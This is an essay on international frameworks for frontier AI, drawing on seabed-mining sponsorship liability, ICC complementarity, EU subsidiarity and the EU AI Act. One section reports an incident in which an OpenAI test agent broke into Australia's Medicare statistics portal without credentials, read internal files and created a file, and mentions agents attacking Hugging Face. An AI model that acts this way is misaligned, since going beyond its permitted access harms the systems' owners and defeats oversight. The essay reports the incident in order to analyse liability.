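The sponsor has a general duty of due diligence, which means it must do its best to make the company obey the rules. The standard is stricter for riskier activities and can rise as scientific knowledge improves. Due diligence also includes precaution, so a sponsor can't ignore plausible signs of danger just because the evidence is incomplete.

A sponsor also has direct obligations, which apply regardless of what the company does. It must help the Authority control mining, apply a precautionary approach and the best environmental practices, and let victims of pollution seek compensation in its courts. If a company hasn't shown that it can obey an emergency order from the Authority, the sponsor must make sure that the company shows this or help the Authority act.

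A sponsoring state that has taken all necessary and appropriate measures isn't liable for damage its company causes, but the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) held that this exemption doesn't cover the state's direct obligations. An AI treaty could therefore make the most important duties direct and specific. Lawyers can argue for years about whether a regulator supervised a developer carefully enough, but they would have much less to argue about if the treaty required the home state to warn affected countries within 72 hours of learning about an incident.

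To show due diligence, the sponsor needs laws, regulations and administrative measures, and must keep them in force and up to date for as long as the company has its contract with the Authority. A contract between the sponsor and the company isn't enough, because other states couldn't enforce it and might never see it. The Authority's environmental rules are minimum standards for the sponsor's laws. Due diligence also requires "a certain level of vigilance" in enforcing them, a phrase the judges took from the International Court of Justice.

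In seabed mining, a sponsoring state doesn't need to have its law in place before the company gets its contract. The company Nauru sponsored signed an exploration contract in 2011, and Nauru passed its seabed minerals law in 2015. A similar delay in AI would defeat the law's purpose, because a developer could train and release several models in four years.

### Sponsoring states "of convenience"

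The judges also said that developing countries should face the same standard as developed ones, unless a specific rule provides for a lighter one. Under a generally lighter standard, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries in poor ones to escape strict supervision. The judges warned against the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience", which would resemble flags of convenience in shipping.

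The judges accepted that states must apply precaution "according to their capabilities", so the requirement may be stricter for a country with more scientific and technical knowledge. This is fair to Nauru but would be dangerous for frontier AI, since a developer could choose a sponsor that has no one able to recognise a warning sign. A small state could instead borrow evaluators from the international body and meet the same standard as everyone else.

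### When does the sponsor pay?

A sponsor is liable for damage connected with its company only if all three of these conditions are true:

- The sponsor failed to carry out its own duties.
- Damage occurred.
- The sponsor's failure caused the damage.

The claimant has to prove the causal link, which the judges said "cannot be presumed". If the company pays for all the damage, the sponsor owes nothing. If several states sponsor the same company, a victim can normally claim the full amount from any of them.

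Suppose an accident does damage of 100 and the mining company can pay only 30.

| What the sponsor did | Company pays | Sponsor pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took all necessary and appropriate measures | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Neglected its duties, but the accident would have happened anyway | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Neglected its duties and so caused the accident | 30 | 70 | 0 |

Some governments argued that the sponsor should pay whatever the company couldn't. The judges found no such fallback liability in the convention. They recognised that this could leave victims without full compensation and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund.

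The rule is defensible. If Nauru had to pay for every accident, however carefully it supervised its company, few small states could afford to sponsor anyone. A sponsor that pays only when it has been careless also has a clearer reason to be careful. But the cost of an unavoidable accident then falls on people who had no say in the project.

States have accepted stricter rules elsewhere. Under the 1963 Vienna Convention on nuclear liability, the state where a plant stands must cover proven claims that the operator's insurance can't, up to a limit. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches an object pays for damage on the ground without proof of fault. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. So even a superpower may pay for harm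 abroad, though the sum was small and the state had launched the satellite itself.

### The Metals Company turns to Washington

The companies that Nauru and Tonga sponsored now belong to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. Canada sponsors neither, because the Authority has in practice looked mainly at where a company is registered. This weakens the rule that the controlling owner's state must also sponsor the company.

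In 2021 Nauru used a clause in the treaty rules that gave the Authority two years to finish its regulations on commercial mining, and the Authority missed the deadline. In early 2025 The Metals Company turned to the United States, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026). The United States has never joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea. It claims that mining in international waters is a freedom of the high seas, and a 1980 American law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license such mining.

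The company's American subsidiary applied in April 2025 for a permit to mine about 25,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed. In January 2026 it filed a new application, covering about 65,000 square kilometres, under a faster procedure that combines the exploration licence with the mining permit (Marine Technology News, *NOAA Determines TMC USA’s Seabed Mining Application is in Substantial Compliance*, 2026). NOAA later found the new application fully compliant with American law, and the company expected the environmental review and the rest of the process to end by March 2027 (MarineLink, *TMC Seabed Mining Application Meets US Federal Requirements*). By November, the company expected a decision by mid-December 2026 (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

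In May, NOAA also certified a separate exploration application, for about 122,000 square kilometres. This allowed NOAA to begin an environmental study, with public comment to follow, but it wasn't a licence, despite the headline in Investing News Network.

American law therefore requires an examination, and it would be unfair to accuse NOAA of simply rubber-stamping the project. But President Trump's administration wants to speed up these permits, and critics doubt that the public can check NOAA's work. On 30 September two conservation groups sued over the certification of one of the company's exploration applications. They say NOAA published none of the relevant material, including studies of environmental effects (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)).

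The company has a fair complaint about the Authority, which had existed for three decades without finishing its mining rules. An AI body that took years to write its standards would give developers the same excuse to leave. The episode also shows that a sponsorship system can do little about a powerful state that stays outside it. The Seabed Disputes Chamber can't hold the United States to a treaty it never joined. If Nauru became much stricter, the company could put more effort into its American applications.

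The convention's parties still have some influence, because under Article 137 they must not recognise rights to minerals mined outside its rules. The Metals Company also relies on a mining ship from Allseas, a company based in Switzerland, which is a party. Members of an AI treaty could likewise refuse models, chips and data centre space to developers whose home state stayed out. They could also withdraw licences from a whole corporate group if one subsidiary trained a frontier model outside the system. As with decertification, both measures would work much better against a small developer than against a leading American or Chinese one.

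### Who would sponsor an AI developer?

A developer might have its registered office in Singapore, an American parent company and a data centre in Norway. Under the seabed rules, Singapore would have to sponsor it as the state of nationality, and the United States as the state of the controlling owner. Norway wouldn't have to, even though its officials could cut off the power if a training run went wrong.

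An AI treaty should give all three a role, based on what each can do.

- The state of registration can refuse the company's licence and fine it.
- The parent company's state can reach the people who make the main decisions, and probably most of the money.
- The state with the data centre can inspect the equipment and stop the computation.

If victims could claim the full amount from any of the three states, Singapore and Norway would have good reason to insist on strict American supervision before they agreed to take part. The risk may be too large for a small state that only rents out land and electricity, so Norway's liability could be limited to damage from its own failures, such as not stopping a run when ordered to. The treaty would also have to define control by who owns the developer and who actually makes its decisions. Otherwise, a developer could find a sponsor through a local subsidiary,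 as The Metals Company did.

Before a state sponsors a developer, it should have a law that lets its regulator refuse and suspend licences, inspect laboratories and data centres, and punish developers that hide incidents. The law should also let foreign victims sue in the state's courts and require the state to enforce the decisions of the treaty's tribunal. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea notes that parties to the seabed system must enforce the decisions of its Seabed Disputes Chamber as they would those of their own highest court.

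Australia is considering part of such a law. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing The Guardian, lists six possible duties for AI companies: maintaining safety controls throughout development and use, managing serious risks, reporting incidents promptly, allowing independent tests, publishing their safety frameworks, and responding when the standards change. These duties would be a good start for a sponsor, but they don't include compensation for people in other countries.

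### The Medicare portal incident

The Australian plans followed a case of cross-border harm. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending for an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme. It found a way to run instructions on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

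OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the company began the review after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed an inbox for security reports from the public. Australian staff didn't see the message until the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office didn't hear of it for nine days.

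OpenAI said it took time to report the breach after discovering it because it was "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI and Anthropic later told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

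No treaty makes the United States responsible for OpenAI. But suppose it had sponsored the company under rules copied from the deep-seabed mining system, and Australia had brought a claim against the United States.

Australia would have a strong argument that the United States breached its duty as a sponsor. A sponsor must have suitable laws, and in June 2026, as ARI points out, no American law in force required a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The United States could reply that it had no warning that test agents would break into foreign websites. That defence would have been much weaker in August, after the Hugging Face attack, because the standard of due diligence rises with knowledge of the danger.

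Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Australia still had to investigate and secure the portal, and it could try to recover those costs, as Canada did after the satellite crash. The seabed convention doesn't define which kinds of damage qualify for compensation, so an AI treaty should specify whether investigation costs do.

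The causal link would be the hardest part to prove. Australia would have to show that a proper American law would have prevented the breach. A rule that kept test agents off the internet would have, but the agent's task was to do research online, so a reasonable regulator might not have required that. A rule that made OpenAI monitor its agents as they worked might have prevented the breach, or might only have revealed it sooner. A reporting rule couldn't have prevented it, and even a duty to report immediately would have saved at most about 29 of the 83 days, because OpenAI apparently didn't know before August.

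Australia would probably win little or no money, but it might get a formal finding against the United States. The judges noted that under general international law a state can be responsible for breaking an obligation even if the breach causes no material damage. Remedies can then include an acknowledgement or an apology, which might embarrass a government but would hardly change its calculations about a profitable model.

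Australia could also pursue the company directly. According to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, published by the news aggregator Head Topics, the police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government is considering a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable measures to prevent their models from causing harm. Prosecutors wouldn't have to show that anyone at the company intended the break-in. But they might still need American help to obtain evidence or bring a suspect to court.

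### Would liability make a home state refuse?

In the earlier example, a model is worth 10 to its home state and causes 30 in harm, 24 of it abroad. The home state bears the other 6, so it gains 4 by approving the model. It will refuse only if it expects to pay foreign victims more than 4, which is one sixth of the harm abroad.

That sounds like a low bar, but a claim can fail at several points. Suppose the developer has no money left, and the victims have a 50% chance of proving that the state neglected its duties. If they do, they have a 50% chance of proving that this caused the damage. If they prove that too, there is a 50% chance that the state obeys the judgment. The expected payment is

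24 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3,

so the state still approves the model.

The treaty could change this by presuming causation once victims have proved neglect, and letting the state try to disprove it. If that raised the second probability to 90%, the expected payment would be 5.4 and the state should refuse. The presumption would also be fairer, since the developer and its regulator hold most of the evidence. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI told it. The treaty should require developers to keep complete records of their agents' actions and give them to the tribunal. The presumption should be stronger against a sponsor whose developer has deleted these records.

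### Insurance and a common fund

Compulsory insurance would partly solve the insolvency problem. The insurer would also have a reason to examine the developer, since it would lose money if the developer were careless. An insurer that understood the model in the example would charge at least 24 to cover the harm abroad, more than twice what the model is worth to its home state, so the project would probably not go ahead. But insurers have little experience of damage by frontier models and would probably limit their cover or exclude the largest disasters.

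A fund could pay for damage beyond that limit. Shipowners are liable for oil spills from tankers without proof of fault, and large tankers must carry insurance. If that doesn't cover the damage, an international fund pays more, up to its own limit, with money from companies that receive oil by sea. Frontier developers could similarly pay into an AI fund in proportion to the computation they use.

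A fund helps victims, but it can weaken the incentive to be careful. If 12 developers in 12 countries shared the 24 of foreign harm equally, the developer that caused it would pay only 2. Its home state would still gain from approving the model. The fund should therefore charge more to developers with a poor safety record, and recover what it pays out from any sponsor that neglected its duties.

Neither insurance nor a fund can undo a death, so the seabed rules on emergency orders are more useful here. They require the company to show in advance that it can obey such an order. A frontier developer could be required to show, before training begins, that it can stop the run and shut down every copy it controls. Its sponsor would have to show that it could do so itself if the company refused. Once the developer has published a model's weights, no sponsor can carry out such an order, so the threat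 of making the state pay later can't replace a strict examination before release.

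## When may an international body override a national decision?

A sponsoring state can be made to pay only after the damage is done. An override would let an international body replace a national decision in time to stop the training run or the release. The EU's data protection board already has a power of this kind, as does the ECB, which can take over the supervision of a small bank. Most governments would want such a power to be an exception, and international law offers two rules that make national action the default. *Complementarity* lets an international court take a case that a state has failed to handle properly. *Subsidiarity* lets a central authority take on only the tasks that states can't do well enough themselves.

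### How the International Criminal Court takes a case

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. Under Article 17 of the *Rome Statute*, it must leave a case to a state that is investigating or prosecuting it, unless that state is "unwilling or unable genuinely" to do so. If no state is investigating, the ICC can go ahead without judging any state's motives.

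The judges look for three signs that a state is unwilling:

- *Shielding*: the state is running the proceedings to protect the suspect from criminal responsibility.
- *Unjustified delay*: the case is moving so slowly that the state can't really intend to bring the suspect to justice.
- *Lack of independence*: the investigators or judges are not independent or impartial, and the way they handle the case doesn't fit such an intent either.

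A state is unable if its justice system has collapsed or is unavailable, so that it can't get hold of the suspect or the evidence, or can't carry out the proceedings for some other reason.

Shielding and lack of independence carry over easily to AI licensing, but there the suspicious sign would be haste instead of delay.

The judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC) decide whether a state has failed to handle crimes properly itself. When a state refers a situation to the court or the prosecutor opens one, the prosecutor must first notify the states that would normally handle the crimes. A state then has one month to reply that it is investigating. If it asks the prosecutor to defer to its investigation, the prosecutor must do so unless the judges authorise the court's own investigation to continue, and can review the deferral after six months. Once there is a case against a specific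 person, the state can challenge the court's right to hear it, normally only once. The prosecutor must then suspend the investigation until the judges rule, though they can allow the prosecutor to secure evidence that might otherwise be lost.

### Two Libyan suspects

In June 2011 the ICC issued arrest warrants for Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of Libya's ruler, and Abdullah Al-Senussi, the head of military intelligence. It suspected both of crimes against humanity during the uprising that year. After the regime fell, the new government wanted to try them at home and challenged the ICC in both cases.

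In the ICC's *Decision on the admissibility of the case against Saif Al-Islam Gaddafi* (2013), the judges required Libya to prove that it was investigating. The government's assurance was not enough, and it had to provide evidence of "concrete and progressive steps", such as witness interviews, official orders or internal reports.

Libya lost the Gaddafi case. A militia in the town of Zintan was holding him, and the government had failed to get him transferred in the 18 months since his capture. Officials couldn't interview two witnesses because they were in detention centres outside government control. Nobody had found him a lawyer. The judges had "no doubt" that the government was trying but concluded that it was unable to prosecute him, so they didn't decide whether it was also unwilling.

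Libya won the Al-Senussi case, although it had the same weak courts and poor security. Al-Senussi was in government custody, and investigators had collected witness statements, written orders, medical records and flight documents. According to the ICC's *Summary of the Decision on the admissibility of the case*, the judges looked for each sign of unwillingness and found none. He had no lawyer either, but the judges attributed this to the security situation, and several local lawyers had offered to represent him.

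Al-Senussi appealed, arguing that Libya wouldn't give him a fair trial. In the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Abdullah Al-Senussi* (2014), the judges held that a state's unwillingness generally means sham proceedings that let a suspect escape justice. Unfairness to the suspect counts as unwillingness only if it is so extreme that the proceedings can't deliver any genuine justice.

Complementarity is therefore quite precise. The ICC could take one case from Libya and leave it another without condemning the whole legal system, which decertification would do. But the two cases show more about how a state can disprove unwillingness than about how anyone could prove it.

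A Libyan court sentenced Gaddafi and Al-Senussi to death in 2015, Gaddafi in his absence. The ICC's prosecutor reviewed the judgment against Al-Senussi and told the UN Security Council in 2016 that she had found no reason to reopen his case, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *Abdullah al-Senussi*. If new facts had undermined the ICC judges' decision to leave the case to Libya, she could have asked them to review it, according to the ICC's summary. An AI treaty should likewise allow decisions to leave a case with a state to be reviewed.

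Libya never handed Saif al-Islam Gaddafi over to the ICC. He died of gunshot wounds in February 2026 (Khaleej Times' *Saif al-Islam, son of late Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi, has been killed* (2026)), almost 13 years after the court's judges ruled that they could try him. An international AI body could likewise win the right to decide on a licence but have no way to stop the training run.

### Subsidiarity and the yellow card

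Where the EU shares a power with its member states, Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union allows it to act only if the member states can't sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the EU can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the proposed action. Kodirov (2018), in *Reinterpretation of the Scope of the Early Warning System by National Parliaments*, distinguishes this test of whether the EU should act, called subsidiarity, from proportionality, which concerns how it should act.

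National parliaments can object to a proposed EU law within eight weeks. Each country has two votes. If the objections reach a third of all votes, or a quarter for proposals on police and criminal justice, this is a "yellow card", and the European Commission, which drafts most EU laws, must review the proposal. The Commission may keep the proposal if it gives reasons. An "orange card" needs a majority of the votes and makes it easier for the European Parliament or the member governments to stop the proposal.

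Parliaments have shown the yellow card three times.

| Year | Proposal | Votes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | rules on the right to strike | 19 | the Commission withdrew it |
| 2013 | a European Public Prosecutor's Office | 18 | the Commission kept it, and a group of states set up the office |
| 2016 | pay for workers sent temporarily to another EU country | 22 | the Commission kept it, and it became law in 2018 |

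Even in 2012 the Commission denied that its proposal breached subsidiarity (Kreilinger, 2016). National parliaments have sent 577 subsidiarity checks and reasoned opinions since 2009, according to the European Parliament (2025), but have never triggered an orange card. The European Parliament considers the procedure too cumbersome and wants to give national parliaments 12 weeks to respond. The Commission opposes lowering the threshold for yellow cards and says this would require a change to the treaties (Agence Europe, *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*).

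The EU's Court of Justice does little to enforce subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where it can do the job better than its member states. The court mainly checks whether lawmakers had enough information to conclude that the EU could do better, and it has never struck down an EU law for breaching the principle. In 2016 it upheld a ban on menthol cigarettes, reasoning that even if states could protect health better on their own, different national rules would divide the European market.

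Subsidiarity has done little to stop the EU from acting, partly because the Commission rules on objections to its own proposals, and partly because judges hesitate to overrule a political judgment about which level of government works better. An AI treaty that relied on a general promise of subsidiarity would probably have the same problem.

### Moving a task or moving a case

Subsidiarity divides power in advance, by type of task. In AI licensing, it would support letting an international body set common pass marks, because no state can set one that binds the others. National regulators could continue to check a developer's accounts or the locks on its data centre. The division would be the same for careful and careless regulators.

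Under complementarity, every case starts at national level and moves to the international body only after the state has failed. This leaves the home state more control, but the international body has to notice the failure, prove it and act in time. A treaty could use subsidiarity to assign the eight steps of licensing and complementarity as a safeguard for the steps that stay national.

### A draft clause

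An override clause for AI licences might look like this.

1. The home state's regulator decides on its developers' licences.
2. The international body may take over a case only if the regulator:
   - granted a licence, or let a training run continue, without carrying out an agreed test;
   - granted a licence although the model had failed an agreed test;
   - withheld evidence for more than five working days after the body asked for it; or
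   - did not genuinely examine the application.
3. Any member state or the body's own staff may request a takeover. They must present specific facts that support one of these grounds. The home state must then prove that the ground doesn't apply, using records made at the time.
4. An independent panel of five decides within 14 days, or within 60 days on the fourth ground. If it misses the deadline, a reserve panel decides within another seven days.
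5. The panel's chair may suspend the licence immediately if the facts appear to prove one of the first three grounds. On the fourth ground, the chair may do so only to prevent serious harm that nobody could undo. The suspension ends when the panel decides, unless the panel extends it until the body has examined a case it is taking over.
6. If the panel approves the takeover, the body examines the application and grants or refuses the licence. The regulator keeps its other cases.
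7. The home state, the developer and affected host states may appeal to a tribunal. The decision stays in force during the appeal, and the panel must reconsider a case if important new facts emerge.

The burden of proof follows the ICC's practice. The person who makes the request has to raise a real doubt, because otherwise a rival could force a regulator to defend every licence. The home state then has to answer, since it holds the records. The panel would mostly check what a regulator did, so experienced auditors could serve on it even if they had never built a frontier model.

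### A regulator that never examined the evidence

Norland, an invented state, licenses a 90-day training run by its developer Dogwood. The licence requires the regulator to test an unfinished version of the model on day 30. Dogwood sends in its own test report, and the regulator files it without testing the model.

Under the treaty, regulators send the international body a dated record of each agreed test. On day 31 the body has no record, so its staff request a takeover. The chair suspends the licence that day, and Dogwood saves its progress and pauses. Norland replies that its officials had read Dogwood's report, but that is no defence to the first ground. The panel approves the takeover by day 45. If the body then needs ten days to test the model and finds nothing wrong, Dogwood resumes on day 55, having lost 24 days.

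Norland might offer to run the missing test on day 35 and keep the case. The ICC decides whether a state can keep a case on the facts at the time of the ICC's proceedings, so a state that starts investigating late can still keep it. There is a good argument for allowing this in AI too, because the clause is meant to get the model tested. But if regulators could always repair a failure, they could skip every test until somebody complained. The treaty could allow each regulator only one late test every two years.

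### A regulator that reached a disputable result

Sudland's regulator tests a finished model from the developer Elm on 100 tasks related to biological weapons. The model passes if it completes no more than the agreed limit of 20, and it completes 17. Two of the regulator's three examiners approve the licence, the third votes against it because she distrusts the safeguards, and all three publish their reasons. A host state then runs a similar test with 100 new tasks, and the model completes 23.

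The panel should reject a takeover. If the model's true success rate were 20%, chance would typically move the score by about four tasks in either direction, so both results could come from honest tests. Sudland ran the test, shared the evidence and explained its decision. In the Al-Senussi case, the ICC's judges similarly asked whether Libya's investigation was genuine, without asking whether they would have done it better.

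But Elm's model could still be too dangerous. Because the clause lets states make their own judgments, it leaves honest mistakes in place. The host state could refuse to recognise the licence, and both sides could agree on a longer test. If the members want the international body to correct honest mistakes too, they need dual-key approval or a power like the one the EU's data protection board has.

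A dishonest regulator could exploit this tolerance. A model with a true success rate of 23% would pass a single 100-task test about 28% of the time. If the regulator ran five such tests with different tasks and reported only the best result, the chance of a pass would be about 80%. Regulators should therefore have to report every test as it happens, including those they later decide not to use.

### What if the training run finishes first?

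Calling a state "unwilling" accuses it of bad faith, which takes time to prove. In the Gaddafi case, the first decision came 13 months after Libya's challenge, and the appeal took almost another year. In the Al-Senussi case, the first decision took six months and the appeal nine more. Dogwood could have finished its 90-day run before either first decision.

The draft clause is much faster, but it may still be too slow. If someone accused Norland on day 31 of not genuinely examining Dogwood's application, the panel could take until day 91 to rule, one day after the run ended. The ICC's procedure also pauses the wrong party for AI licensing. It makes the prosecutor stop while the judges consider a state's challenge, but in licensing the developer would have to stop.

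Pausing a run for 60 days because of an accusation would be expensive, and rivals would be tempted to make false accusations. A lighter order could let the training continue but require Dogwood to keep all its records and ban it from releasing the model, using it inside the company or connecting it to the internet until the panel decided. This wouldn't prevent someone from stealing the model, but it would matter less if the run finished before the panel's decision.

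The first three grounds are faster because nobody has to prove a motive.

| Ground | Main evidence | Likely time to prove | How a regulator might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed test | dated test records | days | run the test carelessly |
| Approval after a failed test | the score and the licence | days | repeat the test until the model passes |
| Withheld evidence | the request and the reply | about a week | send thousands of irrelevant pages |
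| No genuine examination | internal messages, interviews, earlier cases | months | put nothing in writing |

These grounds are also less insulting to governments. A regulator may miss a test because it has too few engineers, and its government could accept a takeover without admitting that it had protected anyone. The ICC similarly took the Gaddafi case by finding Libya unable to prosecute him, while praising its efforts. The fourth ground is still necessary for a regulator that completes the paperwork but ignores the results, though the panel will probably use it only after several suspicious decisions.

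### Do fixed grounds bring back central control?

A government could object that whoever writes the list of agreed tests controls the licences. Suppose an honest regulator has a 2% chance of missing any one test through illness, a broken computer or a mistake. With five required tests, it will miss at least one in about 10% of cases. With 40, the figure is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%, so the international body could take over more than half of the regulator's licensing decisions, even though the treaty presumes that they are made nationally.

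Vaguer grounds carry the same danger. The article *Absolutist admissibility at the ICC* argues that the court's judges have relied on "mere assertions" that national efforts fall short, giving the court priority over states that investigate in good faith. The Al-Senussi decision is evidence against the broadest version of that complaint. But Anita Ušacka, an appeal judge in the Gaddafi case, also thought her colleagues' test was too demanding (ICC, 2014). A panel could similarly keep raising its standard for a "genuine" examination until no regulator met it. With a short list of tests, a government would at least know exactly what it has to do to keep its cases.

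The members should therefore keep the list short, limit it to dangers that cross borders, and require a two-thirds vote to add a test. They could also adopt an improved version of the yellow card. If a third of the members objected that a new test would give the body too much power, the tribunal would decide whether the test was necessary, so the body wouldn't rule on its own proposal. In an emergency, the test could apply for 60 days while the tribunal considered it.

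Even a narrow override clause might not persuade the states that matter most. The International Criminal Court gives priority to national courts, yet neither the United States nor China has joined it. Both might still prefer an override limited to missed tests, failed tests and withheld evidence over having foreign officials examine every licence, because a competent regulator could keep all its cases under the limited override.

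## How does the European Union divide supervision of general-purpose AI?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose AI models from the start through its AI Office, rather than stepping in only after a state fails, as a central authority with an override would. National authorities supervise most of the products that companies build on these models. The EU's AI Act doesn't require a licence for the models or the products, but it is the best available example of states sharing the supervision of frontier AI.

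### Who supervises the models and who supervises the products

The Act distinguishes a *model* from an *AI system*, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool that uses the model. According to activeMind.legal's text of *Article 88*, the Commission has "exclusive powers" to enforce the duties of model providers and must entrust this work to the AI Office. The reason given in the European Commission's *Recital 162* is to make the best use of expertise at EU level. Few engineers know how to test a frontier model, and 27 national regulators would otherwise compete to hire them.

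Every provider must document its model, inform the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with *systemic risk* must also test them for dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can designate other models as having it.

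The Commission can put increasing pressure on a provider:

- It can request documents and information (Article 91).
- It can evaluate the model itself, including through access to source code (Article 92).
- It can require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
- It can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

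A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, and companies that build on a model can report its provider through a special channel, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale comply with EU law, supervise most AI systems. The main exception, in Article 75, is for systems whose provider also made the model.

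### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) had described the Commission's proposal as "further centralisation".

The AI Office already had powers over AI systems whose provider also made the model. The final text of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) gives it exclusive power over them, even if the model and the system come from different companies in the same corporate group. The office also supervises any AI system that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model.

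National authorities kept supervision of some systems even when one company makes both the model and the product. These include systems related to products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, and systems used in critical infrastructure or the courts. They also include some systems that police forces, border authorities and banks provide.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can now enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and order it to keep data. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day the company refuses to cooperate, or up to €5 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion. The AI Office must publish its decisions on violations and name the companies, which can challenge the decisions before the EU's Court of Justice.

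A national authority that suspects a violation in one of these systems can send the AI Office a request with its evidence. The AI Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it decides not to act. Norway's urgent case against Meta took less than four months. National authorities can also ask the Commission to use its powers over a model, but Article 88 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer.

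### A chatbot and a hiring tool

Fir, an invented American developer, trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and offers a chatbot built on it. Gorse, an invented Spanish company, pays for access to the model and builds a tool that ranks job applicants. The AI Office supervises Fir's model and chatbot. National authorities supervise Gorse's tool and the employers who use it. The Act classes hiring tools as high-risk, but the Omnibus delayed the main duties for them until 2 December 2027.

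Suppose that after this date Gorse's tool ranks women below equally qualified men. The cause could be the model's training, Gorse's instructions to the model, or the way an employer set up the tool. Spain's regulator can examine the tool but has no power over the model. If it can't finish its investigation without information about the model, Article 75(3) lets it ask the AI Office, which decides what information is relevant and has 30 days to supply it. Fir and Gorse would probably blame each other, and each regulator might conclude that the fault was in the part it didn't supervise.

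Small changes to the facts can also move the case from one regulator to another.

| Change | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Fir buys Gorse | AI Office, because one group now makes the model and the tool |
| Gorse retrains the model so heavily that it counts as the provider of a new one | AI Office, because Gorse now makes both |
| A very large online platform builds the tool into its service | AI Office, whoever made the model |
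| An employer uses Fir's chatbot to rank applicants | AI Office for Fir, national authority for the employer |

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that retrains a model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the retraining uses more than a third of the original training computation. For Fir's model, that threshold would be 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than most makers of hiring tools could afford.

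Ownership is easier to dispute. If Fir bought 40% of Gorse and chose its chief executive, the regulators would have to decide whether Fir controlled it. The treatment of platforms also matters in practice. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*), so the AI Office would supervise it even if OpenAI ran it on another company's model.

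### Why this isn't licensing

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. It doesn't have to wait for an answer before releasing the model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the Act doesn't make release depend on the result. The AI Office can examine, monitor and suspend, which are three of the eight steps in licensing, but it doesn't receive applications or grant approvals.

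Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). Her officials could refuse permission under a licensing law, but the AI Act requires them to justify restricting the model, and customers may already be using it by then.

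The Act comes closest to licensing with certain biometric systems, some of which will need an outside assessment before sale. Under the Omnibus, the Commission is responsible for that assessment if the AI Office supervises the system, but it must delegate the work to approved testing bodies, which the provider pays. The requirement applies to products for purposes such as identifying people, not to frontier models.

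Notification also depends on developers being honest. A provider that used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model could report 9 × 10²⁴ and avoid the extra duties until somebody checked. In November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote an open letter to EU leaders. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argued that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computation and test results.

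### The first four months of enforcement

The duties on model providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later in August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training content and hadn't taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

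Lawyers disagree on some details. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August and calls them legally binding. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August and notes their title, "Simple request for information". Despite that title, the companies probably had to answer, because the requests concerned models and Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a request about a model. Under the Omnibus, answering a simple request is optional when it concerns an AI *system*.

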